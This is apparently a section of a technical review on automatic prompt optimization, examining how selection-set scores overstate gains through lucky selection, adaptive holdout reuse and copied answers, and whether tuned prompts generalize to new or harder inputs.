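The calculations so far describe the average effect of luck, but a developer may want a margin that the error will almost never exceed. Hoeffding's inequality gives one for a single prompt chosen in advance. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the average score on n random examples differs from the true value by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

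For K prompts, the union bound adds up these probabilities. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2n)).

For K = 100, n = 300 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.12, so with at least 95% probability, all 100 scores, including the winner's, are within 12 points of the prompts' true accuracies. With independent errors, the winner's score was inflated by about 7 points on average for the same K and n. The bound is larger because it covers unlucky cases and holds for any accuracy and any correlation between the prompts.

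Since K appears inside a logarithm, the list can be very long. This is useful for MIPROv2, which fixes its list of combinations before the search begins. For the two-module system with 104,976 combinations, 300 separate selection examples give a margin of 16 points. The margin covers every combination on the list, so it holds even though MIPROv2 uses earlier scores to decide which one to try next.

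Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, showed that the margin can be smaller if the candidates tend to get the same examples right. If one candidate's score is close to its true value, a very similar candidate's score must be fairly close too. They studied 66 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Taking this similarity into account allowed about four times as many classifiers to be evaluated on the same test set with the same guarantee.

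### When earlier scores influence the next prompt

GEPA and TextGrad write new prompts by editing old ones that scored well on the selection examples, rather than choosing from a fixed list. Each new prompt depends on those examples, even if the model that writes it never reads them. Hoeffding's inequality requires the examples to be a random sample that had no influence on the prompt, so the union bound over the K prompts that the optimizer happened to try no longer applies. Using scores on a holdout (a set of examples kept back for checking) to decide what to try next on the same holdout is called adaptive reuse.

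Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used random data to show how reusing a holdout set can inflate scores. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. Each check had revealed only a little about the holdout's chance correlations, but the classifier combined hundreds of them.

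*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how quickly such errors can grow when someone deliberately attacks a competition in which participants submit lists of yes-or-no labels and see their scores. The attacker submits k random lists, keeps those that score at least 50% and takes a majority vote among them. The vote's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount proportional to √(k/n), whereas the error for a fixed list of candidates grows only like √(ln k/n). Quadrupling the submissions therefore doubles the overstatement, while going from 100 to 400 fixed prompts raises the union bound with n = 300 by only 8%.

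The √(k/n) rate comes from counting all the prompts an optimizer could have written. If each answer is right or wrong, an average score over n examples has n + 1 possible values. After k − 1 scores there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible histories, and each could lead to a different next prompt. A union bound must cover all of these prompts, so its margin is about 43 points with 20 candidates and 300 examples. The count is larger still for GEPA, which uses the score on each example separately to decide which prompt to edit.

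Methods from adaptive data analysis, the field that studies this problem, reduce the number of possible histories by revealing less about the holdout data. Thresholdout, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's average score on the training set with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the random-data experiment, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

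The Ladder, a simpler method by Blum and Hardt, reports a new best score only if a candidate beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The score can improve by that margin only a limited number of times, so there are few possible sequences of reported scores, and the error grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. TextGrad keeps a prompt only if it beats the current one, which also limits how much information the search gets from the validation set, although TextGrad requires no minimum improvement.

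These methods need more data than most prompt developers have. With 100 candidates and 300 examples, the Ladder's proof gives a margin of error of about 50 points at best. Thresholdout needs more than a million holdout examples, using the constants in its proof, to keep 100 answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment and said that the proof's settings were not meant for direct use.

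Ordinary optimizers also inflate scores much less than a deliberate attack does. Mania and colleagues noted that researchers had reused the ImageNet test set for almost a decade, and newly collected images showed little or no overfitting from the reuse. But that set has 50,000 images, far more than the reused selection sets in Hu and Tang's loops, where the final prompt's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

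They also found that the inflation may slow itself, because once a lucky prompt becomes the current one, later edits have to beat its inflated score. With 16 examples, edits accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that the model predicted. Edits accepted later, against a prompt that the loop had already selected, overstated theirs by 5.2 points. The inflation still accumulated, and the need to beat an inflated score may also have blocked some real improvements.

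Another approach is to let the search finish and then measure with other examples. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the winning prompt's score from the average performance a tuning procedure would deliver on new data if it were rerun. Their method, SIREN, takes a shortlist of finished prompts and a separate pool of examples. It repeatedly splits the pool, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to evaluate them, and averages the results.

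SIREN's guarantees apply to that shortlist and weighting rule, not to a new run of the optimizer. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another also gets only about 10% more weight. The estimate is therefore for a nearly even mix of the shortlisted prompts, while a developer would normally deploy only the best one.

### Bounds that depend on the wording

Another kind of bound covers every possible prompt at once, including those written in response to earlier scores. PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") do this by assigning each prompt a probability before anyone looks at the examples. A less probable prompt gets a wider margin. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, used a language model to supply the probabilities. Their bound states that,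 with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new inputs ≤ error on the n examples + √((ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1)),

where P is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt's text. If there were K equally probable prompts, ln(1/P) would be ln K, much as in the union bound. A short, fluent prompt is much more likely than a random string of the same length, so it carries a small penalty.

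Two prompts for detecting hate speech show how large the penalty can be. For "Is this hate speech?", ln(1/P) was 17.4 when the language model had first read a description of the task. For a longer question that listed race, religion and other characteristics, it was 83.3. At δ = 0.05, the margins are 22 and 40 points with 300 examples, and 4 and 7 points with 10,000. If a page-long prompt of the kind GEPA writes has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each adds 2 to ln(1/P), the margin with 300 examples is above 100 points, which is too large to put any limit on the error.

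Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using a short description of each class as the prompt. For handwritten ImageNet prompts, the bound on the error was 31.9% and the test error was 25.6%. For prompts built one token at a time to maximize training accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the bound was 6.3% and the test error was 2.8%. When they gave some of the training images false labels, training and test accuracy fell together, which suggests that short prompts have little capacity to fit noise. But with only 20 images per class, the CIFAR-10 bound rose to 63.4%, while the test error was 13.8%.

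Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to make the bound useful for small datasets by choosing better probabilities. Before calculating P, they gave the language model a sentence saying that the aim was to find labels for hate speech detection, which makes a relevant question more probable and so reduces its penalty. They then tuned a yes-or-no prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 150 to 300 examples, minimizing the bound instead of the error alone.

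The tuned prompt was "Is this hate speech?". Its bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. Without the explanatory sentence, tuning gave a bound of 73.4%, adjusted for the number of examples, and a test error of 14.9%. Tuning for accuracy alone gave a test error of 14.1%. The differences in test error could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. The experiment also covered only one dataset.

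A bound of 46.8% is an advance because earlier methods often gave bounds above 100% with so little data. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that it is still too loose to be useful on its own. It was 34 points above the prompt's training error. If a developer instead sets aside 150 examples and scores the finished prompt on them once, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of only 9 points at the same confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are more valuable for explaining why short prompts overfit so little, and for justifying the choice of a simpler prompt when two score about the same.

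The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, so it doesn't cover harder questions or a different group of users. It applies to a prompt running on one model, and the same prompt may do worse on another. The bound limits only the error measured by the chosen metric, even if that metric rewards the wrong thing. Akinwande and colleagues point out that the model must also not have been trained on the examples, which is hard to verify when a company doesn't publish its training data.

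### Answers copied into the prompt

Content specific to the development examples also inflates scores. If a prompt contains the answer to a development question, the system can get that question right without being any better at the task. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tested how much of the overstatement comes from such copying.

One experiment used GEPA to tune two prompts of a system that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Wrong answers received a reward of 0, and correct ones received up to 1, depending mainly on whether the cited pages worked, were relevant and supported the claims. The feedback, selection and test questions came from different source articles. In the main run, tuning raised the average reward by 0.202 on the 24 selection questions but by only 0.079 on the 500 test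 questions. The selection result therefore overstated the gain by 0.123.

Nearly half the words in the winning prompts were an answer key of feedback questions copied out with their answers and source addresses. The key probably doesn't explain the optimism, because it had no answers to the selection questions, which were about other topics. Lumer and colleagues also ran the prompts on the 24 feedback questions that the optimizer had read, where the key should have helped most. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on the test set. The score for correct answers was 0.92 with both the starting and the tuned prompts, so the system could already find most of the answers without the key.

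They attribute the optimism to selection on a small set with a noisy language-model judge. The expected-maximum formula supports this. Changes in reward on single test questions had a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 questions has a standard error of 0.065. GEPA tried six new candidates in that run. If their errors were independent, choosing the best would add about 0.08 to the winning score. The remaining 0.04 of the optimism is well within chance for such a small set. In two more runs of the optimizer, the optimism was 0.160 and 0.034. This wide spread is also more consistent with luck than with a stable effect of copied answers.

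Copying can inflate the score much more when the system lacks the answers and the optimizer reads the same examples used to score its prompts, as in the hearsay run that used the test cases as feedback. Using separate examples for feedback and selection prevents this inflation, unless the two sets contain near-duplicates. It doesn't prevent a prompt from winning by luck. Reducing that risk requires more selection examples or fewer candidates.

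Lucky selection inflates the score and may lead the optimizer to pass over a better candidate, but it adds nothing to the prompt's text. Copied answers make the prompt longer and could distract the model. On new questions about the feedback topics, Lumer and colleagues found a gain of 0.071 for topics whose answers were in the prompt and 0.154 for the others, with 48 questions in each group. However, removing the copied material lowered the average reward on 100 test questions from 0.767 to 0.731, a difference that could be due to chance. The copied material therefore had no clear effect on quality. A developer can find such material by reading the prompt, but needs new examples to detect a lucky score.

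## How much of the gain remains on fresh inputs of the same kind?

Calculating optimism takes four scores, two for each prompt. Few studies publish all four, and even fewer repeat the whole optimization. Lumer and colleagues did both. They ran GEPA three times on their research agent and tested the winning prompt from each run on the same 500 questions.

The average reward on the selection questions rose by 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147 in the three runs. On the test questions it rose by 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112, so between 39% and 76% of the gain remained. All three gains on the test questions are unlikely to be due to chance. The run with the smallest gain on the selection questions produced the second-best prompt, so a higher score on those questions didn't reliably mean a better result on the test questions.

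Most other experiments lack at least one of the four scores, or report only one run, and their results are harder to interpret.

### What generate-and-select achieves by itself

Chen tested how much elaborate optimizers add to generate-and-select. The simple optimizer in this audit picks a few training examples at random and gives them to a language model, which writes a new prompt for the task. The optimizer scores the prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 selection examples, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and starts again. The training examples appear in the final prompt only if the model copies them.

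Chen compared this optimizer with GEPA and the largest preset of MIPROv2 on the six benchmarks that Agrawal and colleagues used. The table shows test scores for GPT-4.1 Mini. The average also includes PUPA, the privacy benchmark, where generate-and-select scored 4 points higher than GEPA.

| System | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
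| Starting prompts | 36.1 | 40.3 | 48.1 | 40.0 | 55.8 | 50.2 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.0 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 46.7 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| GEPA | 65.0 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Generate-and-select | 59.0 | 54.7 | 51.5 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 61.1 |

GEPA and generate-and-select both averaged 61.14, a held-out gain of almost 11 points. Generate-and-select, a simple optimizer, used fewer than half as many rollouts on average (1,761 against 3,936) and cost about a third less. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and almost 5 points higher on LiveBench-Math. On Qwen3-8B the averages were also close, at 62.5 for GEPA and 62.1 for generate-and-select, and GEPA led on HotpotQA, AIME and LiveBench-Math. These tasks take several steps of searching or reasoning, so reading a record of where a run went wrong may help. Chen did not test the effect of reading these records separately from the other parts of GEPA.

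The exact tie is a coincidence that depends on the choice of budgets. Generate-and-select scored 45.7 on HoVer in a first run with 620 rollouts. Chen replaced that run in the table with one of 7,068 rollouts, about the same as GEPA's budget. With the first run, the average would have been 59.6. On HotpotQA, Chen instead kept the shorter run in the table, which scored 59.0, although a longer run scored 63.7.

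The audit also has too few runs to rank the optimizers. Each entry comes from one run. When Chen ran generate-and-select several times, the table shows the run with the best selection score, and the stated budget covers only one run. Chen describes the results as points on a cost-performance curve, not as a statistically reliable ranking.

The audit includes a cleaner comparison on single prompts. The optimizer StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts, and Chen removed only this training. On Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, accuracy on a group of standard classification tasks was 76.7% with the training and 77.1% without it. Training added 1.8 points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 2.3 points on a group of tasks with freely worded answers.

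These results come from three runs each, but the scores are too high because Chen used the test set to choose among prompts. Following the original StablePrompt protocol, Chen took the five prompts that did best in training and reported the best test score among them. This affects both versions of the optimizer, so the comparison between them is still informative.

### Do the largest gaps measure overfitting?

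Chen also published the winning prompt's selection score for four of the generate-and-select runs. The table adds the starting prompt's test score, which is needed to calculate the held-out gain.

| Run | Selection score | Test score | Starting prompt's test score | Generalization gap | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1 Mini | 96.7 | 51.5 | 48.1 | 45.2 | 3.4 |
| IFBench, Qwen3-8B | 88.3 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.3 |
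| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | 80.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 47.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |

Every tuned prompt did better than the starting prompt on the test set, even though the gaps are large. On AIME, the gap was almost three times as large for GPT-4.1 Mini as for Qwen3-8B, but the held-out gain was the same.

Chen doesn't report the starting prompts' selection scores, so the audit alone can't distinguish optimism from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. Some of the missing information is available elsewhere.

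Chen followed Agrawal and colleagues' protocol for IFBench, which tests prompts on constraints that don't appear in the selection examples. The formula for lucky selection can roughly separate the effect of these unfamiliar constraints from luck. Chen's IFBench budget is enough to score 20 candidates on 30 examples each. Suppose all 20 had a true accuracy of 85% on the familiar constraints. If their errors were independent, luck would add about 12 points to the winner's score and bring it to 97%, close to what Chen observed. The other 33 points of the gap would be due to the unfamiliar constraints.

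AIME is closer to a test on inputs of the same kind, since the selection and test problems come from the same competition in different years. A run logged in DSPy's *Tutorial* on AIME suggests that the test problems were no harder for GPT-4.1 Mini than the selection problems, and may have been easier, even though the model could have seen the older selection problems in its training data. With the starting prompt, it solved 17 of 45 selection problems from 2022 to 2024 (37.8%) and got 70 of 150 attempts right on the 2025 test problems (46.7%).

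Lucky selection better explains the AIME gap. Chen's optimizer compared 20 prompts on only 15 problems. If each prompt had a true accuracy of about 50%, independent errors would inflate the winner's score by 24 points, most of the 32-point gap. The 15 problems may also have been easier than average. Chen's sample isn't the one in the DSPy run, so only the starting prompt's score on Chen's 15 problems could show whether they were easier.

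Small sets can produce gaps in either direction. *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on another prompt optimizer, split 130 examples from a hiring assistant into two halves and scored finished prompts on both. It measured agreement with the correct labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On one label, kappa was 0.44 higher on the development half than on the other for SPEAR's prompt and 0.33 higher for TextGrad's, but 0.21 lower for GEPA's. The paper attributes these gaps to the small split. If one half had simply been easier, all three gaps would have had the same sign, so some of the difference must come from how each prompt handled particular examples.

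The held-out gains on IFBench and AIME are also uncertain. The 3.4-point gain on IFBench amounts to 10 of 294 test examples. AIME has only 30 test problems, and running each one five times doesn't make the set more varied. But GEPA's gain on AIME was similar in three separate experiments with GPT-4.1 Mini, at 8 points in Chen's audit and 10 in both the original paper and the DSPy run.

The scores themselves agree less well. The starting prompt scored 40.0 in Chen's audit, 46.7 in the DSPy run and 49.3 in the original paper. In the audit, GEPA's tuned prompt scored 48.0, below the starting prompt's 49.3 in the original paper. A gain is therefore meaningful only if the same researchers measured both prompts under the same conditions.

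The DSPy run also shows that a prompt can help on new problems even when it contains a lot of material from old ones. The metric's feedback included full written solutions, and the tuned prompt is several pages of notes on particular types of problem. One note includes the full solution to an old question about 100 numbers, with its answer, 41/800. One candidate reached 51.1% on the selection problems, so the winner's apparent gain on those problems was at least 13 points, compared with 10 on the test set.

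### More candidates or better selection examples?

Chen extended three of the generate-and-select runs to test whether a larger budget helps. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget from 620 to 1,860 rollouts raised the selection score but lowered the test score. The selection score exceeded the test score by 20.95 points on one model and 13.50 on the other. The selection and test problems come from one shuffled pool, so a systematic difference in difficulty can't explain these gaps. Their size is consistent with luck in selection. The larger budget is enough to score 60 candidates on 30 problems each, and choosing the highest scorer would inflate its score by about 21 points if errors were independent and by less if they were correlated.

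Luck in choosing the winner doesn't explain why the test score fell, though. If candidates vary in quality and their scores contain random noise, the top scorer of 60 should on average be slightly better than the top scorer of 20, even though its score is more inflated. Some of the later candidates may have suited those 30 selection problems in particular. The fall could also be chance, since Chen reports only one longer run for each model and the test set has only about 120 problems.

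The other two extensions turned out differently. On HotpotQA, six times the budget raised GPT-4.1 Mini's test score by almost 5 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 1. On HoVer, the larger budget raised test scores by 9 points on GPT-4.1 Mini and almost 13 on Qwen3-8B, and the gaps were at most 3.3 points. With that many candidates and so few selection examples, independent errors would have produced gaps of more than 20 points. Perhaps the candidates succeeded and failed on mostly the same claims, which would leave less room for luck. Or the selection claims may have happened to be hard, which would hide the inflation. The starting prompt's selection score would help distinguish these explanations.

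The choice of selection examples can matter as much as their number. Chen compared three selection sets for AIME with Qwen3-8B, whose starting prompt scored 47.3 on the test set:

| Selection set | Selection score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 problems in the file | 73.3 | 46.0 | 27.3 |
| 15 problems chosen at random | 66.7 | 55.3 | 11.4 |
| All 45 problems | 55.6 | 53.3 | 2.3 |

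The prompt chosen on the first 15 problems did slightly worse than the starting prompt, while the one chosen on 15 random problems did 8 points better. Chen concludes that a representative set matters more than a large one, and used random samples in the rest of the audit. The 9-point difference between these two prompts equals 14 of 150 attempts, or about three problems, so this single comparison is weak evidence. But a random sample takes no extra effort, and the first items in a file may share a source or topic.

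The random set of 15 and the full set of 45 led to prompts of similar quality, but the selection score was much further from the prompt's true accuracy with the smaller set. A small random set may therefore be enough to find a prompt but useless for estimating its accuracy.

### Is prompt optimization a coin flip?

The audit's average gains were large, and most came from benchmarks where the starting prompt did badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion on four other tasks. They tested six methods, including OPRO, DSPy-style bootstrapping and APE, an early generate-and-select optimizer. Each method tried about 100 prompts on 20 training questions. They then tested the resulting prompts on 100 other questions and repeated every combination of method and task three times.

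With Claude Haiku 4.5, 49% of the 72 runs scored below the starting prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip, since a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven 91% of the time (binomial test, p = 0.91). The results look different when broken down by task.

| Task | Starting prompt | Average of six methods | Best method | Methods above the starting prompt |
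|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 6 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 1 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 | 2 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 | 2 |

All six methods raised the average score on HelpSteer2, the best by 6.8 points. On the other three tasks, most methods did slightly worse than the starting prompt. If every individual HelpSteer2 run also beat the starting prompt, then 35 of the 54 runs on the other tasks (65%) fell below it. The overall figure of 49% is lower because it includes the HelpSteer2 runs.

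Counting signs also ignores the size of each change. A loss of 0.1 points counts as much as a gain of 6.8. Across the 24 averages for each method and task, the mean loss was 0.8 points and the mean gain was 2.9. The overall mean was a gain of 0.9 points, all of it due to HelpSteer2. Even if gains and losses were equally likely, changes of these sizes would make optimization worth trying, at least on tasks like HelpSteer2.

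The binomial test also wrongly treats the 72 runs as independent. The 18 runs on each task share a starting prompt and a set of test questions, so if the starting prompt's measured score were a point too high by chance, all 18 comparisons would be biased toward failure. This matters most on the three tasks where the changes were small. Even with 72 runs, the experiment covers only four tasks, which is too few to show how often tuning helps in general.

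On Amazon Nova Lite, a cheaper model, 14 of the 24 averages were below the starting prompt's score, three equaled it and seven exceeded it. The mean change was a loss of about 0.4 points. Both the direction and the size of the changes fit the pessimistic reading for this model.

#### Twenty questions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to scores on 20 questions being too noisy to pick the best of 100 prompts, and to iterative methods overfitting those questions. Training scores exceeded test scores by up to 5.6 points. They defend using only 20 questions by arguing that most developers have no more than that, and that needing hundreds of examples would itself be an important weakness in an optimization method.

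That is a fair point about developers with 20 examples, but the conclusion then applies only to them. If most candidates were about as good as the starting prompt, lucky selection would also produce these results, with small gains and losses in roughly equal numbers.

The researchers found no gap between training and test scores for APE and recommend this kind of optimizer as having "no overfitting risk". That can't be true in general, because an optimizer that doesn't work in rounds can still select a prompt that scored well by luck. Chen's generate-and-select runs had some of the largest gaps in the literature. APE may have shown no gap because its test questions were a little easier than its training questions, or because its graded scores varied less than right-or-wrong answers do.

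#### Why HelpSteer2 was different

HelpSteer2 requires ratings against a rubric, written in JSON. Claude Haiku can produce JSON but writes ordinary prose by default. Every method that scored 74 or more arrived at the same structure. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "can but doesn't", meaning that the model has an ability it doesn't use until prompted. The other three tasks accept free text, which the model already writes well.

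The explanation fits the results and would account for a gain that holds on new questions, since the format applies to all of them. However, the researchers proposed it after seeing that one of the four tasks had improved. A direct test would add one sentence about the format to the starting prompt and measure how much of the 6.8 points it recovers. The task alone may not determine the gain, since only one of the six methods improved Nova Lite's HelpSteer2 score, by 2.1 points.

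### Why GEPA's results look so much better

In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA beat the starting prompts on all six benchmarks with both models. It did so again in Chen's separate runs, where the gains averaged about 11 points on each model. These comparisons also share starting prompts and test questions, so treating the 24 wins out of 24 as independent would repeat the mistake in the binomial test. The size of the gains is more convincing evidence. On HotpotQA, which had 300 test questions, they ranged from 20 to 31 points, far more than chance could produce.

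One obvious difference is the amount of data. Agrawal and colleagues had 300 selection examples for three of their benchmarks, 15 times the number of training questions Zhang and colleagues had. But data can't be the whole explanation, because GEPA gained 10 points on AIME with 45 selection problems, and Chen's generate-and-select gained almost 11 points on average with at most 50 selection examples per benchmark.

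GEPA's written feedback may be another reason. Lumer and colleagues ran GEPA on their research agent with separate comments on each aspect of a citation, then with the same reward reduced to one number. On 120 test questions, the reward rose by 0.075 with the comments and fell by 0.021 without them, averaged over only two runs each. Written feedback isn't necessary on every task, since Chen's simple optimizer works without it, but it may matter when the reflection model can't diagnose failures from a single number.

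The difference is probably how much the starting prompt leaves out. The HotpotQA system began with one-line instructions and had to coordinate several searches, so the optimizer had a lot of useful information to add. On XSum, where the task is to write a short summary of a news article, a capable model needs little further instruction. PUPA began at about 79 and still rose to 94, so a low starting score isn't required. The gain seems to depend on whether the task has a rule or format that the model can follow but that the starting prompt doesn't mention.

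Chen's audit supports this. Generate-and-select did best on tasks that depend on following instructions precisely, and its prompts were mostly short statements of what the output should look like. Its IFBench prompt had 259 tokens, while GEPA's had 1,254 and scored 1.7 points lower. On HotpotQA, however, the longer prompt scored higher.

### Repeated runs and stronger starting prompts

A developer usually runs an optimizer once, so the spread between runs matters as much as the average. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) studied this spread with GPT-4o mini on arithmetic word problems requiring three or four operations, with 30 problems for tuning and 50 for testing. MAGE adds a memory of earlier runs, several objectives and an adjustable evaluator to a GEPA-style optimizer.

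| Prompt | Average test score | Standard deviation | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 62.4 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Fixed "think step by step" prompt | 68.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Fixed prompt written for arithmetic | 70.0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Singh's version of GEPA | 34.0 | 7.0 | 5 |
| MAGE | 46.4 | 7.3 | 5 |
| MAGE variant with 5 candidates per round | 55.6 | 17.5 | 3 |

All the reflective optimizers made the prompt worse on average, and a fixed, untuned prompt beat them all. MIPROv2 didn't help either. When Singh started it from a prompt with step-by-step reasoning, the score went from 71.1 to 68.9, a change well within the variation between runs.

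The variant's standard deviation was much larger with five candidates per round than with three, where it was 4.7. Singh argues that more diverse candidates raise the average and make the outcome less predictable, but acknowledges that a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise.

There are reasons to doubt the 28-point loss for GEPA. Singh wrote a new version of the optimizer instead of using the published one. The starting prompt got about 33% of the tuning problems right but 62% of the test problems, a difference that chance would rarely produce if the two sets were equally hard and scored in the same way. Singh also says some of the training scores need checking, because no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 41.7%. The scoring code might also have missed correct answers if the tuned prompts changed their format.

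A small generalization gap can be misleading, because tuning may still have lowered the test score. In the one GEPA run with published training scores, accuracy on the tuning problems rose from 33.3% to 40.0%. The average test score after tuning was 34.0%, only about 6 points below the final training score but about 28 points below the starting prompt's test score of 62.4%.

Other experiments did not show the loss or the wide spread. On a set of logic problems, Singh's version of GEPA scored 79.2, the same as the starting prompt, with a standard deviation of 2.4. *ESPO* (2026), which introduces another optimizer, reports three runs of each method on seven benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GEPA's test scores had an average standard deviation of 1.8 points. In Lumer and colleagues' three runs, the gain varied but never disappeared. Singh's results therefore better support the claim that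 a very small tuning set can be dangerous than the claim that GEPA usually does harm.

The comparison with fixed prompts is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on how Singh implemented GEPA. A general instruction to think step by step added 5.6 points without any tuning examples. In *ESPO*, when GEPA started from a strong prompt, it kept lengthening the prompt with minor rules while accuracy stagnated. Many published gains, including those on HotpotQA, are measured from a one-line starting prompt. A developer who has already written a careful prompt should expect a smaller gain, and using that prompt as the baseline would show whether tuning adds anything.

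## Do the gains carry over to harder or different inputs, and can the optimizer be made to generalize?

A held-out test can miss overfitting to the special cases of one data source. Test examples from the same source as the development set contain the same special cases in roughly the same proportions, so a rule that suits only those cases raises the score on both sets. After a distribution shift, those cases may no longer occur or may need a different rule.

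*TextReg* illustrates the problem by comparing two rules in a prompt for counting objects. A rule to list each item before counting applies to every question, while a rule about tomatoes applies to almost none. Suppose 5% of the questions in the original source involve tomatoes, and the rule corrects the model's answers to all of them. The rule then adds 5 points on both the development set and a test set from the same source. On questions about furniture, it adds nothing and still takes up space in the prompt.

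A rule can also work for every question in the source and fail on harder ones. Suppose a tuned prompt tells the model to list every possible order of the objects in a puzzle. This is quick and reliable for three objects, which have only 6 possible orders, but not for seven, which have 5,040.

### How TextReg discourages narrow rules

The optimizer that the paper introduces, also called TextReg, is a modified version of TextGrad. Its design starts from a measure of how inefficient a prompt is:

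inefficiency(p) = C(p) × W(p)

Ideally, the optimizer would minimize the task error plus a penalty based on C(p) × W(p), where C(p) is the length of the prompt in tokens and W(p) is the narrowness of its rules. A long prompt full of widely useful rules can then get the same penalty as a short prompt with narrow ones. If W ran from 0 to 1, 300 tokens at a narrowness of 0.1 and 60 tokens at 0.5 would both give a product of 30.

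Nobody can count how many future inputs a rule will apply to, so TextReg never calculates this number. It uses language-model calls to push the prompt in the same direction, in three stages:

1. **Filter the criticism.** A language model sorts each criticism into a general fix, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only general fixes, without their names and numbers. It also consults a list of earlier rules with a count of how often each has come up, since a rule that many different examples suggest is more likely to be general.
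2. **Check the edit.** Another call compares the new prompt with the previous one, rule by rule. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, TextReg writes instructions for shortening it. If the rules have become narrower, it writes instructions for broadening them.
3. **Rewrite with both kinds of feedback.** The next rewrite has to address the task criticism in a way that also follows these instructions. If the two conflict, the task criticism takes priority, so a long or specialized rule can still enter the prompt.

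### Tuned on three objects, tested on seven

The main experiment tuned prompts on three tasks: logical deduction puzzles with three objects, puzzles that follow three objects through a series of swaps, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It then tested the prompts on versions of the puzzles with five and seven objects and on two other sets of arithmetic problems, SVAMP and MultiArith. Qwen2.5-7B ran the prompts during tuning, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the rewrites, and four other small models ran the finished prompts. The optimizers' scores are averages over four tuning runs.

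The table shows some of the 24 combinations of model and test task. REVOLVE is a method related to TextGrad that also tracks how the system's answers change from round to round. The plain prompt and the starting prompts all ask the model to think step by step, so the plain prompt's results show roughly how each model did before tuning.

| Test model and task | Plain prompt | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
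|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tracking, 7 objects | 48.5 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, deduction, 5 objects | 52.6 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, deduction, 7 objects | 50.5 | 46.4 | 38.7 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, tracking, 7 objects | 33.9 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 39.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, tracking, 7 objects | 89.1 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, SVAMP | 90.4 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
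| Phi-3.5 Mini, MultiArith | 97.0 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 |

TextGrad scored below the plain prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations, REVOLVE in 12 and TextReg in 2. TextReg had the best or tied-best score in 20, all but the last four rows of the table, but its advantage over the plain prompt came mostly from the tracking puzzles. Averaged over the four models, it gained about 12 points on tracking and 2 on deduction, and stayed level on the arithmetic sets. Outside the tracking puzzles, its main benefit was avoiding the losses that TextGrad caused.

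A test on three-object puzzles would not have revealed that harm. On held-out three-object deduction puzzles, run on the model used for tuning, TextGrad raised accuracy from 91.0% to 92.2%, slightly more than TextReg, which raised it to 91.5%. With five objects and the other four models, TextGrad averaged 49.8%, well below TextReg's 56.9% and also below the plain prompt's 55.2%.

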